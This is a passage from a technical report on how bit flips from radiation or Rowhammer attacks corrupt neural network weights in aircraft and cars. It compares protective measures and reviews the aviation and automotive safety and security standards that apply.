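Checking for errors in two parameters is much harder than checking for two flips in one. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters but 88.5 million pairs of them. The fast method took about six minutes to examine every parameter for one property. If a pair took as long as a single parameter, examining every pair would take about 27 days on the same processor. Enough processors would make that practical, but two uncertain parameters also give looser limits than one, so more cases would need the slow solver. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

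Proofs about bit flips in a single parameter don't cover most of the errors that ECC can't correct. A 64-bit memory word holds eight 8-bit weights, and there are 2,016 ways to flip two of its bits. Both bits are in the same weight in only 224 of these, or 11%.

However, a proof aimed at these errors would need to cover only the pairs of parameters that share a memory word. An ACAS Xu network has fewer than 47,000 of those, out of 88.5 million pairs in total. At the same speed, the fast method would check them in about 20 minutes, though the looser limits would again leave more undecided. Engineers would have to know exactly how the computer arranges the weights in memory, and a software update that changed that arrangement would invalidate the proof.

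No such shortcut helps against the Rowhammer attack in *ROBBIN*, which caused at least 70 flips in the smallest 8-bit network. No published work from 2026 seems to extend proofs of this kind to larger networks or to several corrupted parameters. The ACAS Xu results are also for retrained research networks, so no network in service in an aircraft or car appears to have a published proof that it tolerates even one bit flip.

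## Tests of protective measures

An engineer could argue for protecting a vehicle's memory well and leaving the network alone, because nobody would need to know which bit errors are dangerous if the network always received correct parameters. This argument is stronger for some vehicles than for others, depending on the resources each protection requires, how well it handles random errors, and how well it withstands an attacker who knows about it.

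### Error-correcting memory

The usual error-correcting code (ECC) adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word, which increases memory use by an eighth. It works well against radiation. At the highest upset rate estimated earlier, a network the size of Supercombo, the OpenPilot driving network, would have about 1.5 bit flips per thousand hours at sea level. If 1% of particle strikes flip several bits, ECC would leave one uncorrected error in about 67,000 hours. The memory would still report that error if only two bits in the word had flipped. For a car that faces only random errors, ECC and a sound response to its reports therefore provide most of the benefit claimed for analyzing adversarial bit errors.

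ECC has been less effective against attackers. VUSec's *ECCploit* (2018) described a reliable way to flip bits that completely bypassed ECC, which prominent researchers and companies had considered fairly good protection against Rowhammer. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a full attack on Intel servers with DDR4 memory and ECC, and GPUThor has since taken over a computer through a graphics card with ECC on.

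Other protections are meant to prevent the flips. Most DDR4 memory refreshes the rows next to one that a program reads unusually often. Abumandour and colleagues attacked a desktop computer with this protection on, and still reduced ResNet50's median accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6%. A computer can also refresh all its memory more often. The researchers who developed Phoenix, a Rowhammer attack on the newer DDR5 memory, recommend tripling the refresh rate, which stopped the flips on their test systems, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). They add that memory chips already in use can't be updated, so these will stay vulnerable for many years. This matters for cars because they keep the same chips for most of their lives.

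An operating system can also keep different programs in physically separate parts of the memory, so that one program can't hammer another's weights. Abumandour's group cite a system called Citadel that does this and uses 7.2% more memory on average. It would stop a malicious component from hammering the driving network's weights, but it wouldn't prevent bit errors caused by cosmic rays.

### Duplicate and triplicate computers

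A vehicle can run the network on two computers and compare the outputs, which can reveal an error but not which computer made it. With three computers, the vehicle can use the majority output, so the result is still correct if one computer is wrong. These setups need two or three times as much computing hardware and power.

Voting works well against random errors. Suppose a network of Supercombo's size runs without ECC at 40,000 feet, at the highest upset rate, and one bit in a thousand is dangerous. A single computer would have a dangerous flip on about one in 240 ten-hour flights. With three computers, two would have dangerous flips on the same flight about once in 19,000 flights. Reloading the parameters every hour would reduce this to about once in 190,000 flights, because both flips would have to occur within the same hour.

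These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all three computers load their parameters from one corrupted file, each uses −0.43 where the trained weight was 0.85. Their outputs match, so comparing them does not reveal the error. To detect the corruption, each computer has to check the file against a value that the manufacturer signed before the file left the factory. This check does not detect corruption that happened before the signing.

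DeepDyve, a 2020 design that needs less computation, uses a smaller, different network to check the main one. If the two disagree, it runs the main network again. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) puts the extra computation at 9.1% on CIFAR10 images. The checker has its own parameters, so a corrupted file for the main network would not affect it.

Abumandour's group adapted their attack to DeepDyve by flipping 20 bits in each of the two networks. DeepDyve then flagged more than 96% of inputs. However, running the main network again couldn't produce the right answer because the wrong parameters were still in memory. DeepDyve suits brief errors in a calculation, but if parameters are corrupted, the computer also has to reload them.

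### Checksums and reloading

A checksum is a short number calculated from the parameters. The manufacturer calculates it from a clean copy, and the vehicle recalculates it at intervals from the parameters in memory. If the two differ, the vehicle reloads the parameters. A good 32-bit checksum would miss about one random corruption in four billion, however many bits had flipped.

An attacker can defeat a simple checksum, such as one that adds up the 8-bit weights. Suppose two of the weights are 85 and −43. Flipping the top bit of each subtracts 128 from the first, making it −43, and adds 128 to the second, making it 85, so the total stays the same. A checksum that depends on a secret key prevents this, because the attacker can't work out which flips would leave the checksum unchanged.

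The main overhead of checking the parameters is the time needed to read them. Supercombo's convolution weights occupy about 23 megabytes. If the memory delivers 10 gigabytes a second, reading them takes 2.3 milliseconds, so one check a second would use about 0.2% of the memory's time. Cinque, the much larger OpenPilot model, has 381.6 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take 76 milliseconds to read, so one check a second would use nearly 8% of the memory's time.

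Some designs save time by checking only the most likely targets. HASHTAG checks the layers that a gradient search would attack, and RADAR concentrates on the top bits of 8-bit weights. NeuroPots plants decoy weights that attract such a search and then checks the decoys. According to Yan, Qiu and Zhang, it stopped 93.3% of attacks and made the network 9.7% slower. Abumandour's group argue that their own attack would get past all three, because it uses no gradients and flips bits in the 32-bit biases. They did not test this, but it follows from what the designs leave unchecked, a gap that a checksum over every parameter avoids.

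### How far a car travels before a check

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that checks its parameters every $T$ seconds can travel up to $30T$ metres before it detects a corrupted one. A random flip occurs, on average, halfway between two checks, so the average distance is $15T$ metres.

| Time between checks | Longest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (every run of OpenPilot's network) | 1.5 m | 0.75 m |
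| 0.25 seconds | 7.5 m | 3.75 m |
| 1 second | 30 m | 15 m |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 150 m |
| 1 minute | 1,800 m | 900 m |

The check and the reload also take time, say 0.2 seconds in total. With a check every second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second could then drive on wrong parameters for 1.2 seconds, or 36 metres. In the simulations by Zhao's group, flips that steered OpenPilot to the right caused a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average, which would leave the car 0.12 seconds to correct its course. Checking every quarter of a second would leave 0.87 seconds. Even this may be too little on a motorway, because some of the simulated hazards must have developed faster than average, and the simulated cars started at only about 15 metres per second.

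Other corruptions take longer to cause a hazard. When Schmedding and colleagues corrupted Learning by Cheating, the research driving program, hazards appeared one to two seconds into the run. With random flips in OpenPilot, they typically appeared after five to ten seconds. Checking every four seconds would probably be often enough for those flips in OpenPilot, but not nearly often enough for Learning by Cheating or for the flips that Zhao's group chose. Engineers therefore need to test how the corrupted network drives before they can choose $T$ sensibly.

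An attacker who knows when the checks run can flip the bits just after each one, so that the errors remain until the next. Running the checks at random times makes this harder. The attacker may also flip the same bits again after a reload, so if two checks fail within a short time, the car should switch to a backup or hand control to the driver.

### Limits on the range of values

Ranger, which clips a network's intermediate results to their normal range, takes almost no extra time. The earlier tests on Learning by Cheating showed that it works well against errors in early layers but not against errors near the output. Schmedding's group also tested Ranger on that program with errors in the 500 most important weights. It made the program safer on a curve, on a straight road and at an intersection, in every kind of weather tested, even though the group had recorded the normal ranges only in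 cloudy conditions.

Learning by Cheating stores its weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the worst flips produce values far outside the normal range. Ranger had no effect on the 8-bit networks that Abumandour's group attacked. In 91% of the layers where it clips values, its limits were the smallest and largest values that the 8-bit format allows, so no wrong value could exceed them. The flipped biases had already pushed results to these limits, where clipping could not change them.

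The group then tried stricter limits, with a separate range for each channel of each layer. The attack's success rate on ResNet50 fell from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it was still at least 96.8% on the other five networks.

### Training a network to tolerate errors

Stutz and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network tolerates bit errors much better if its training includes corrupted copies of the weights. Against an attacker who could flip up to 320 bits, training with adversarially chosen flips reduced the error rate on CIFAR10 from above 90% to 26.22%. Such training adds no memory use or running time once the network is in use. But a network that gets a quarter of its images wrong is still unfit to drive a car, so training can't replace detecting the corruption and reloading the weights.

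Another approach is to train a network with one-bit weights. Flipping that bit changes the weight from one modest value to another, so no single weight can do outsized damage. Abumandour's group report that this raises the average number of flips the 2019 search needs on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541. However, the biases keep their high precision, because storing them in one bit would reduce accuracy too much. The group's attack on the biases would therefore have the same targets as before.

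### Moving the dangerous bits

ObfusBFA, the system from Yan, Qiu and Zhang, is designed to make a planned attack no better than a random one. Each time the network loads, it inserts a random number of zero-weight neurons and layers that pass on their input unchanged. The network's outputs stay the same, but the real weights move in memory. An attacker who flips a bit at a location calculated beforehand will usually hit a harmless one.

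Researchers tested one protective measure against six attacks, four on parameters and two on program code. On one of the networks, which reads German traffic signs, three attacks that aimed for specific wrong answers succeeded at least 98.7% of the time without protection and at most 4.9% of the time with it. A fourth attack, which aimed to lower overall accuracy, reduced it from 84.26% to 18.14% without protection and had no effect with protection.

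The table compares ObfusBFA with three other protections on ResNet-32, a CIFAR10 network. BIN and RA-BNN are versions of the one-bit approach. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds several early exits to a network and chooses at random which one gives the answer. TBT is an attack that plants a trigger, and TA-LBF is an attack that changes the answer for one chosen image.

| Protection | TBT succeeds | TA-LBF succeeds | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
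|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 100% | – |
| ObfusBFA | 8.1% | 1.9% | +0.01 |
| Aegis | 19.9% | 6.3% | −1.26 |
| RA-BNN | 74.5% | 100% | −1.71 |
| BIN | 94.8% | 100% | −2.26 |

One-bit training makes it harder to ruin a network altogether, but it gave little or no protection against an attacker who wanted one particular wrong answer. (BIN probably didn't make TBT more effective. The figures without protection come from a separate test.)

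Yan, Qiu and Zhang also tested an attacker who knows how ObfusBFA works but not the random numbers it used. This attacker flips every bit near the original location, up to 11 positions on either side. The attacks still mostly failed, but the test seems too easy. One extra neuron in an image network often has more than a hundred weights, so the bit the attacker wants has probably moved much further than 11 positions. A harder test would use an attacker who could find out the new layout. The researchers suggest changing the layout about every ten minutes to keep attackers from finding it out.

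On a small CIFAR10 network, ObfusBFA added 6.6% to the running time. It doesn't protect against radiation, because particles hit bits at random. It also relies on random flips being nearly harmless, which isn't true of the 32-bit biases in a quantized network. Abumandour's group therefore expect their attack to work against it, though they haven't tested this.

Flips in program code need a different protection, because a checksum on the weights would not detect them. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) attacked networks that a compiler had turned into standalone programs, and needed an average of 1.4 flips, compared with 12 to 24 for earlier attacks on weights. The same team then developed BitShield, a defence for such programs (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, *BITSHIELD*, 2025). It calculates gradients while the network runs and stops the program if they leave their normal range. A checksum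 protects the monitoring code, which an attacker could otherwise disable by flipping its bits.

Yan, Qiu and Zhang, who developed ObfusBFA, compared it with BitShield on ResNet50. BitShield stopped 97.9% of code attacks and made the network 8.22% slower, while ObfusBFA stopped all of them without slowing it. An independent test would be useful, since the three were testing their own method. A car using BitShield would need a backup, because it would have no output once BitShield stopped the program.

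### Codes built for network weights

Ordinary ECC treats weights like any other data. A code designed for a network can use the weights themselves to hold the redundancy. Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, slightly adjust a trained layer so that every column in its table of weights $H$ adds up to zero. With $a$ as a list of ones and $x$ as the layer's input, the outputs $y$ must then add up to zero as well:

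$$a^{T}y=a^{T}Hx=0$$

Suppose a column holds the weights 0.85, −0.30 and −0.55, which add up to 0. If an error changes the first weight to −0.43, the column adds up to −1.28. When that column receives an input of 1, the outputs also add up to −1.28, which reveals the error without a separate check of the weights.

Because the sum doesn't show which weight is wrong, Lu's group also make the weights satisfy 500 random linear equations. When the sum isn't zero, a program looks for the smallest total correction that makes the stored weights satisfy every equation again. This identifies the errors as long as only a small share of the weights are wrong. In a CIFAR10 network whose last layer has 5,120 weights, accuracy held steady with up to 210 random errors in that layer.

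The network needs no extra parameters, but the 500 equations have 2.56 million coefficients, 500 for each weight they protect. A vehicle would have to store these coefficients, reuse them across layers or regenerate them from a short starting number. Lu's group acknowledge that finding the correction also takes more computation than ordinary ECC.

The tests used random errors of moderate size rather than bit flips, and they did not include an attacker. In an 8-bit version, the two flips that swap the weights 85 and −43 would get past the quick check if both weights were in the same column, because the outputs would still add up to zero. The program would therefore not start looking for an error.

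In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) use a conventional binary error-correcting code but hide its check bits inside the network. They first flip random bits in one layer at a time to find the layers where errors reduce the network's accuracy most. They then protect the top few bits of each weight in those layers and store the check bits in the lowest bits of less sensitive layers. A secret key determines where the check bits go and which weights the code groups together. In the stronger version, each group has 12 weights and the code can correct 12 errors, so an attacker could flip the sign of every protected weight without doing any damage.

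Five hundred chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 10.1%, and the code restored it to 94.9%. An attacker who knew about the code needed 23 times as many errors to do the same damage as without it. SANAI takes no extra memory. Rahaman's group also designed a circuit that checks weights on their way into the processor. The circuit would add 0.41% to the chip's area and cause no delay. A car with this circuit could detect a flipped bit before the network used the weight, instead of up to $T$ seconds later.

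Accuracy reportedly stays within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of bits flipped. This assumes that errors occur only in the protected layers and that the memory holding the check bits has none. Errors caused by radiation or an attacker would not be confined in this way, so the figure is probably too optimistic for a vehicle.

### When memory protection is enough

Engineers can skip the search for dangerous bits if the vehicle checks every parameter against an independently verified reference before each use and can continue safely when a check fails. This is easy with a small network. An ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network takes up 13,305 bytes at 8 bits per parameter, and memory that delivers 10 gigabytes a second can read it in about 1.3 microseconds. A flight computer could check the whole network before every run and keep several spare copies. In most of the ACAS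 Xu networks in the formal proofs, flipping a single bit could change the advice, but this would matter much less with these checks and copies in place.

The same approach could work for Supercombo, because a full check would take 2.3 of the 50 milliseconds between runs. It would fail for Cinque at the same frame rate, because reading all its parameters takes 76 milliseconds. Without a circuit that checks the weights as they load, engineers would have to check some parameters more often than others. To decide which, they would need to know which errors are dangerous and how quickly each leads to a hazard.

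They need the same knowledge when they can protect only part of a network. SANAI can protect at most about 48% of a network's weights, because it stores their check bits in the spare bits of the other layers. Protecting far fewer can be enough if the layers are chosen well. With 24.8% of its weights protected, ResNet-18 kept its accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of bits were flipped. But Rahaman's group chose those layers by their effect on accuracy, and a layer that matters little for accuracy may still matter for steering.

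Choosing which parameters to protect by size alone can be a serious mistake. In a quantized image network, protecting only the 8-bit weights, which hold most of the parameter bits, would leave out the biases, where random flips do far more damage. Once an analysis had shown that the biases were the weak point, a manufacturer could store several copies of each using little extra memory.

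## What aviation and road-vehicle rules require

Whether a manufacturer has to search a network for dangerous bits depends on the rules for approving the car or aircraft. Some of these rules are law, while others are voluntary technical standards or guidance in which a regulator describes one acceptable way to meet the law. Most of them deal with either random faults or deliberate attacks, and different engineering teams usually apply the two kinds.

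### How unlikely an aircraft failure must be

Airliners must comply with rule 25.1309. The US version is federal law, and the European one is part of CS-25, the specifications that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses to certify large aeroplanes. Under both, the worse the effects of a failure, the less likely it must be. A catastrophic failure, which Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training company, defines as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The pre-2024 wording of the US rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, gives no number for this phrase. By convention, it means a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour, as Sofema Aviation Services (2024) explains in a summary of CS-25.

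These are the usual limits for each severity. The assurance level determines how much evidence developers must produce to show that they have kept design errors out.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | $10^{-7}$ | B |
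| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | $10^{-3}$ | D |

The limits come from guidance, so an applicant can propose another approach. *System Design and Analysis* (2022), a draft circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the rule.

If one bit in a thousand is dangerous, the earlier radiation estimates imply that a network the size of Supercombo at 40,000 feet would have between $4\times10^{-6}$ and $4\times10^{-4}$ harmful flips per hour without ECC, and a hundredth of that with ECC. If every harmful flip caused the failure in question, the network with ECC would meet the limit for a major failure, but it would meet the limit for a hazardous failure only at the low end of the range and would miss the limit for a catastrophic one.

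According to Sofema's summary, CS-25 requires more than a low probability of catastrophic failure. Engineers must also assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and the aircraft has to survive the failure. The FAA wrote the same principle into the US rule in 2024.

Among the safety rules, the ban on catastrophic single failures comes closest to a worst-case analysis of a network. If one flipped bit counts as a single failure, then even the worst single flip must not be catastrophic. BFAVerifier addressed a similar question by allowing one flip in an ACAS Xu network.

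However, engineers can usually satisfy the rule without looking at individual bits. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the final version of the circular, has them identify failures in the functions of the whole aeroplane, its systems and its equipment. They can assume that a computer's output might be wrong in any way, and add an independent computer or monitor to keep the aircraft safe when it is. This works if the monitor handles every kind of wrong output. On Qantas flight 72, the comparison between three units failed to handle two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

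The rules are less strict about several failures at once. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier edition of the circular, engineers can disregard a combination of failures if it is extremely improbable. By the earlier estimate, separate particle strikes would flip two particular bits on the same ten-hour flight about once in two quadrillion flights, so a safety assessment could leave out that pair. This probability doesn't apply when an attacker flips both bits, but the safety assessment isn't designed for attackers. Sofema's list of outside events includes lightning, bird strikes and cabin fires, and explicitly excludes sabotage.

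### Standards for aircraft software, electronics and radiation

DO-178C is the standard for airborne software, and DO-254 covers custom chips and other complex electronics. Both are mainly about preventing design errors. Neither is law, but regulators accept both as a way to comply, and most suppliers follow them. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D. It sets no failure rate for software, because a design error is either in the program or not.

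DO-178C was written for conventional programs, but its provisions for "parameter data items" could apply to a network's weights. A parameter data item is a file of values that affects what the software does without changing its code. The developer must show that the file is correct and complete, and the loading process must detect a corrupted or partial load. If a bit in memory changes during flight, the response depends mainly on the system's safety assessment and the protection the engineers chose.

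In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA expects DO-178C-style methods to work for neural network software, with possible additions for problems such as memory management. Existing hardware guidance covers custom chips but not graphics processors, whose programs can interfere with one another in very complex ways. EASA therefore wants new guidance for graphics processors. This could matter a great deal for a network's parameters, because the most effective Rowhammer attack described earlier targeted the memory of a graphics card.

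EASA's certification memorandum *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2018) gives a method for analysing these effects on aircraft, engine and propeller systems. It replaced part of *CM-SWCEH-001*, an earlier EASA memorandum on airborne electronics. EASA's memoranda are guidance and don't create new requirements.

The IEC 62396 series is the international standard for radiation effects on avionics. Its first part, *Process management for avionics* (IEC, 2016), describes the radiation at altitudes up to 60,000 feet and how to design electronics for it. Another part (IEC, 2013) provides methods for whole systems, and their results become evidence for certification. China has a standard with a very similar scope, *GB/T 34956-2017* (Standards of China, 2017). SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published AIR6219, a worked example of including neutron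 effects in a safety assessment (The Auditor, *New aerospace standard explores the effect of radiation*).

After the Qantas accident, ATSB's *Single event effect general risk to avionics* noted that there was still no formal requirement to consider single event effects. In recent certifications, including those of the A380 and A350, EASA had nevertheless asked applicants to consider both single and multiple bit upsets.

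EASA's bulletin *Single Event Effects on Aircraft Systems caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (2021) informs operators and manufacturers about these effects. In an earlier edition, EASA concluded that radiation effects in general were not an unsafe condition that would justify a legally binding airworthiness directive. In November 2025, however, it issued a directive for the A320's flight control computer.

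Engineers analyze the memory that holds a network's parameters like any other memory, and their safety assessment includes the flips that ECC doesn't correct. If they don't know what a wrong parameter would do, they can assume that every remaining flip is harmful. Under that assumption, an unprotected network of Supercombo's size would have up to 0.42 harmful flips an hour at 40,000 feet. No regulator would accept that for an important function, so the manufacturer would have to protect the memory or show that most flips are harmless. This method is sound for random errors and doesn't require anyone to find the worst bit.

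### How aviation rules treat attackers

The main security standards for aircraft are DO-326A, which sets out the process, and DO-356A, which provides the methods. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, publishes the same texts as ED-202A and ED-203A. The standards are voluntary, but managing security risks is mandatory. According to EASA's concept paper, a 2020 decision added this requirement to the certification specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft. In the United States, the FAA has imposed similar conditions on individual aircraft types, and it proposed a general rule in August 2024.

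Aviation security rules concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with an aircraft's systems. The applicant identifies ways an attacker could cause harm, reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and verifies the protections through analysis, testing and reviews. DO-356A also includes "refutation", in which testers try to prove that the protections don't work.

A malicious program that used Rowhammer on a flight computer would count as such an interaction. The hidden circuit board in the drone experiment by Hsiao's group is less clear, because DO-326A excludes physical attacks from its definition. For Rowhammer, assessors would examine how an attacker could reach the memory. If the computer accepts only signed software and has no connection to the passengers' network, they may reasonably conclude that this route is closed, and they don't need to know which bits an attacker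 would flip.

EASA also points to two recent EU regulations that set information security requirements for approved organisations. One has applied since October 2025. These rules are relevant because an attacker's program could reach a vehicle's computer through a supplier.

### EASA's plans for machine learning

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper, which covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). The paper is guidance for applicants before formal rules exist, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

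EASA currently accepts machine-learning components only if they contain no items at assurance level A or B. This limit keeps networks out of functions where their errors could be catastrophic or hazardous, and it probably reduces the danger from corrupted parameters more than anything else in the paper. EASA set the limit because its experience is limited and ways to show compliance with the hardest objectives are lacking. It intends to revisit the limit as it gains experience, and identifying dangerous bits will become more urgent if the limit is relaxed.

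The paper's robustness objectives concern the network's inputs. Applicants test the network with sensor noise, difficult conditions such as snow and fog, and inputs chosen to make it fail. EASA suggests that applicants could search for such inputs with an optimisation program, and names the type that BFAVerifier uses to search for bit flips. None of these objectives mentions parameters changing in memory.

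Applicants must also verify that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer has not changed its behaviour. A quantized network could pass this check because its outputs are almost the same as the original's, even if the conversion left it with 32-bit biases, where one random bit flip can ruin the output.

On security, EASA asks applicants to identify threats specific to machine learning and suggests three kinds of attack to consider:

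- evasion, another name for input attacks;
- poisoning, in which an attacker alters data to change how the algorithm behaves;
- oracle attacks, in which an attacker learns about the network by submitting inputs and observing the outputs.

Poisoning is the attack most similar to an adversarial bit error. But the check for poisoning that EASA gives as an example takes place before the network enters service, so it would miss a backdoor that an attacker planted later with Rowhammer.

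Other parts of the paper are broad enough to cover bit errors. Applicants must list the ways a machine-learning component can fail and how to detect each one. EASA also wants these systems to fail safely when they face "unforeseen and novel" security threats. An EASA specialist could use either provision to ask about corrupted parameters, but an applicant might not think to include them.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the proposal was the first step in the rulemaking and that the public had three months to comment. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases it on Issue 02, so the new rules may well start from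 the same focus on inputs and data.

EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, is general. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it planned a second proposal for 2026, to connect the first to existing rules for each area of aviation. In a status paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal. No part of this package is law yet.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026, and still called it a proposed issue in the September status paper. The proposal extends the guidance to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to Level 3, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. Silent corruption is more serious at Level 3 because there may be nobody on board to notice the aircraft behaving strangely.

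### The US roadmap and the joint industry standard

The FAA's 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance is a plan for developing methods and creates no obligations for manufacturers. It separates "learned" AI, whose parameters stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and treats learned AI as the easier place to start. A bit flip undermines this distinction because it changes a learned network without retraining.

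SAE and EUROCAE have a joint working group on a process standard for AI in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The standard was still in preparation when EASA published Issue 02. Its first edition is to cover networks whose training ends before they enter service. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation by Waller, lists the group among EASA's partners and shows EASA's consolidation of its AI guidance running until 2027. Like DO-178C, the standard would be voluntary, but it could become the usual way to comply if regulators accept it.

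### Standards for faults in cars

The rules for cars include fewer legal requirements for computer faults, and leave more to voluntary standards.

| Document | Subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | Voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that has no fault | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles without a human driver | Voluntary |
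| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | Law in countries that apply it, including EU members |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | Law in countries that apply it, including EU members |

Manufacturers often require their suppliers to follow the voluntary standards, and after an accident a court may treat those standards as the state of the art. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and federal law doesn't require them to follow any of the documents in the table.

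ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. For random hardware faults, the standard sets these targets:

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous random failures per hour | below $10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-8}$ |
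| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |

The targets for ASIL B are recommendations, and ASIL A has none. The single-point fault metric is the share of faults that are either harmless or covered by a protection:

$$\text{SPFM}=1-\frac{\sum(\lambda_{\text{SPF}}+\lambda_{\text{RF}})}{\sum\lambda}$$

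Here $\lambda$ is the rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware, $\lambda_{\text{SPF}}$ is the rate of dangerous faults with no protection, and $\lambda_{\text{RF}}$ is the rate of dangerous faults that get past a protection. The latent fault metric covers faults, such as a defect in the ECC circuit, that stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous.

Based on the earlier estimates, a network of Supercombo's size would have between $1.5\times10^{-5}$ and $1.5\times10^{-3}$ flips per hour at sea level. If one bit in a thousand is dangerous, the rate of harmful flips without ECC is at least $1.5\times10^{-8}$ per hour, which is too high for ASIL D. With ECC, it is between $1.5\times10^{-10}$ and $1.5\times10^{-8}$, which meets the target over most of the range. But the target covers all the hardware that could cause the same hazard, so parameter flips could account for only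 part of it.

If the calculation covered only the parameter memory, the same network would score 99.9% on the single-point metric without any ECC, above the 99% required for ASIL D. The score rises as dangerous bits become rarer. That is reasonable for random faults, but the score shows very little about the danger from an attack.

An annex to the software part of ISO 26262 recommends ways to detect unintended changes to calibration data, such as the numbers that tune an engine controller after developers have built the program. These include plausibility checks, duplicate copies and error-detecting codes. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a network's weights as calibration data, and an error-detecting code would protect them better than a plausibility check. It can follow this advice without knowing which change to the weights would do the most harm.

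ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when every part is working as designed. It excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. If a network with correct parameters misses a pedestrian in fog, engineers would analyse the failure under ISO 21448. If the network misses the pedestrian because a neutron flipped a bit, they would use ISO 26262. If an attacker flipped the bit, they would use ISO/SAE 21434.

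ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is the first international specification devoted to the safety of AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI components, so it covers random bit flips in a neural network. The causes in its scope do not include deliberate attacks.

UL 4600 is less specific. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor reviews it. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address but lets the manufacturer choose the numerical targets. The safety case would be a natural place to discuss worst-case bit flips. UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to driver-assistance systems such as OpenPilot.

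### Standards and laws on attacks against cars

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers list what an attacker might target, rate the harm and estimate how feasible each attack is. One method, given in an annex, scores feasibility by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity for access and equipment that an attack requires. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

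A Rowhammer attack on a car that runs an open-source driving network might require an expert (6 points) and difficult access to the car's computer (10), but only public knowledge of the network (0) and no special equipment (0). If mapping the weak memory cells takes four days, the time adds 1 point, for a total of 17, or medium feasibility. If the malicious program can run for only an hour a day while the car is in use, the mapping takes over three months. The time then adds 17 points instead, for a total of 33, or very low feasibility.

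This example is only an illustration, but it shows how much the result depends on the attack route. The score has no separate entry for how many flips the network can withstand, but a careful assessor would still consider that number, because an attack that needs two flips takes less time to prepare than one that needs 200. The standard allows a search for the worst bits, but no step specifically requires one.

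UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling cars in many countries. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cyber risks and must assess the risks for each vehicle type. Many manufacturers follow the ISO/SAE 21434 standard to do this, although the regulation doesn't require it.

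An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider. One is unauthorised access to falsify the configuration parameters of a vehicle's key functions, such as brake data and the airbag threshold. Falsified weights in a driving network would fit this description well, though the list doesn't mention neural networks. The annex's countermeasure is access control, which stops an unauthorised program from writing to protected data. Rowhammer gets around that protection because it flips bits in the weights without writing to them.

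UN Regulation 157 was the first binding international rule for cars that can drive themselves in limited conditions. It covers automated lane keeping and requires compliance with Regulation 155 and an audit of how the manufacturer handles faults. Regulation 171, from 2024, covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. The UN forum for vehicle rules has since prepared a broader regulation on automated driving, which was scheduled for adoption in June 2026. The drafts rely on an audited safety case, tests and reports from vehicles in service, so bit errors would come up mainly if the manufacturer or the auditor raised them.

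EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation from all causes combined. In principle, this includes deaths caused by bit flips, but nobody can use accident statistics to estimate how many deaths a deliberate attack would add if no such attack has happened.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft and cars

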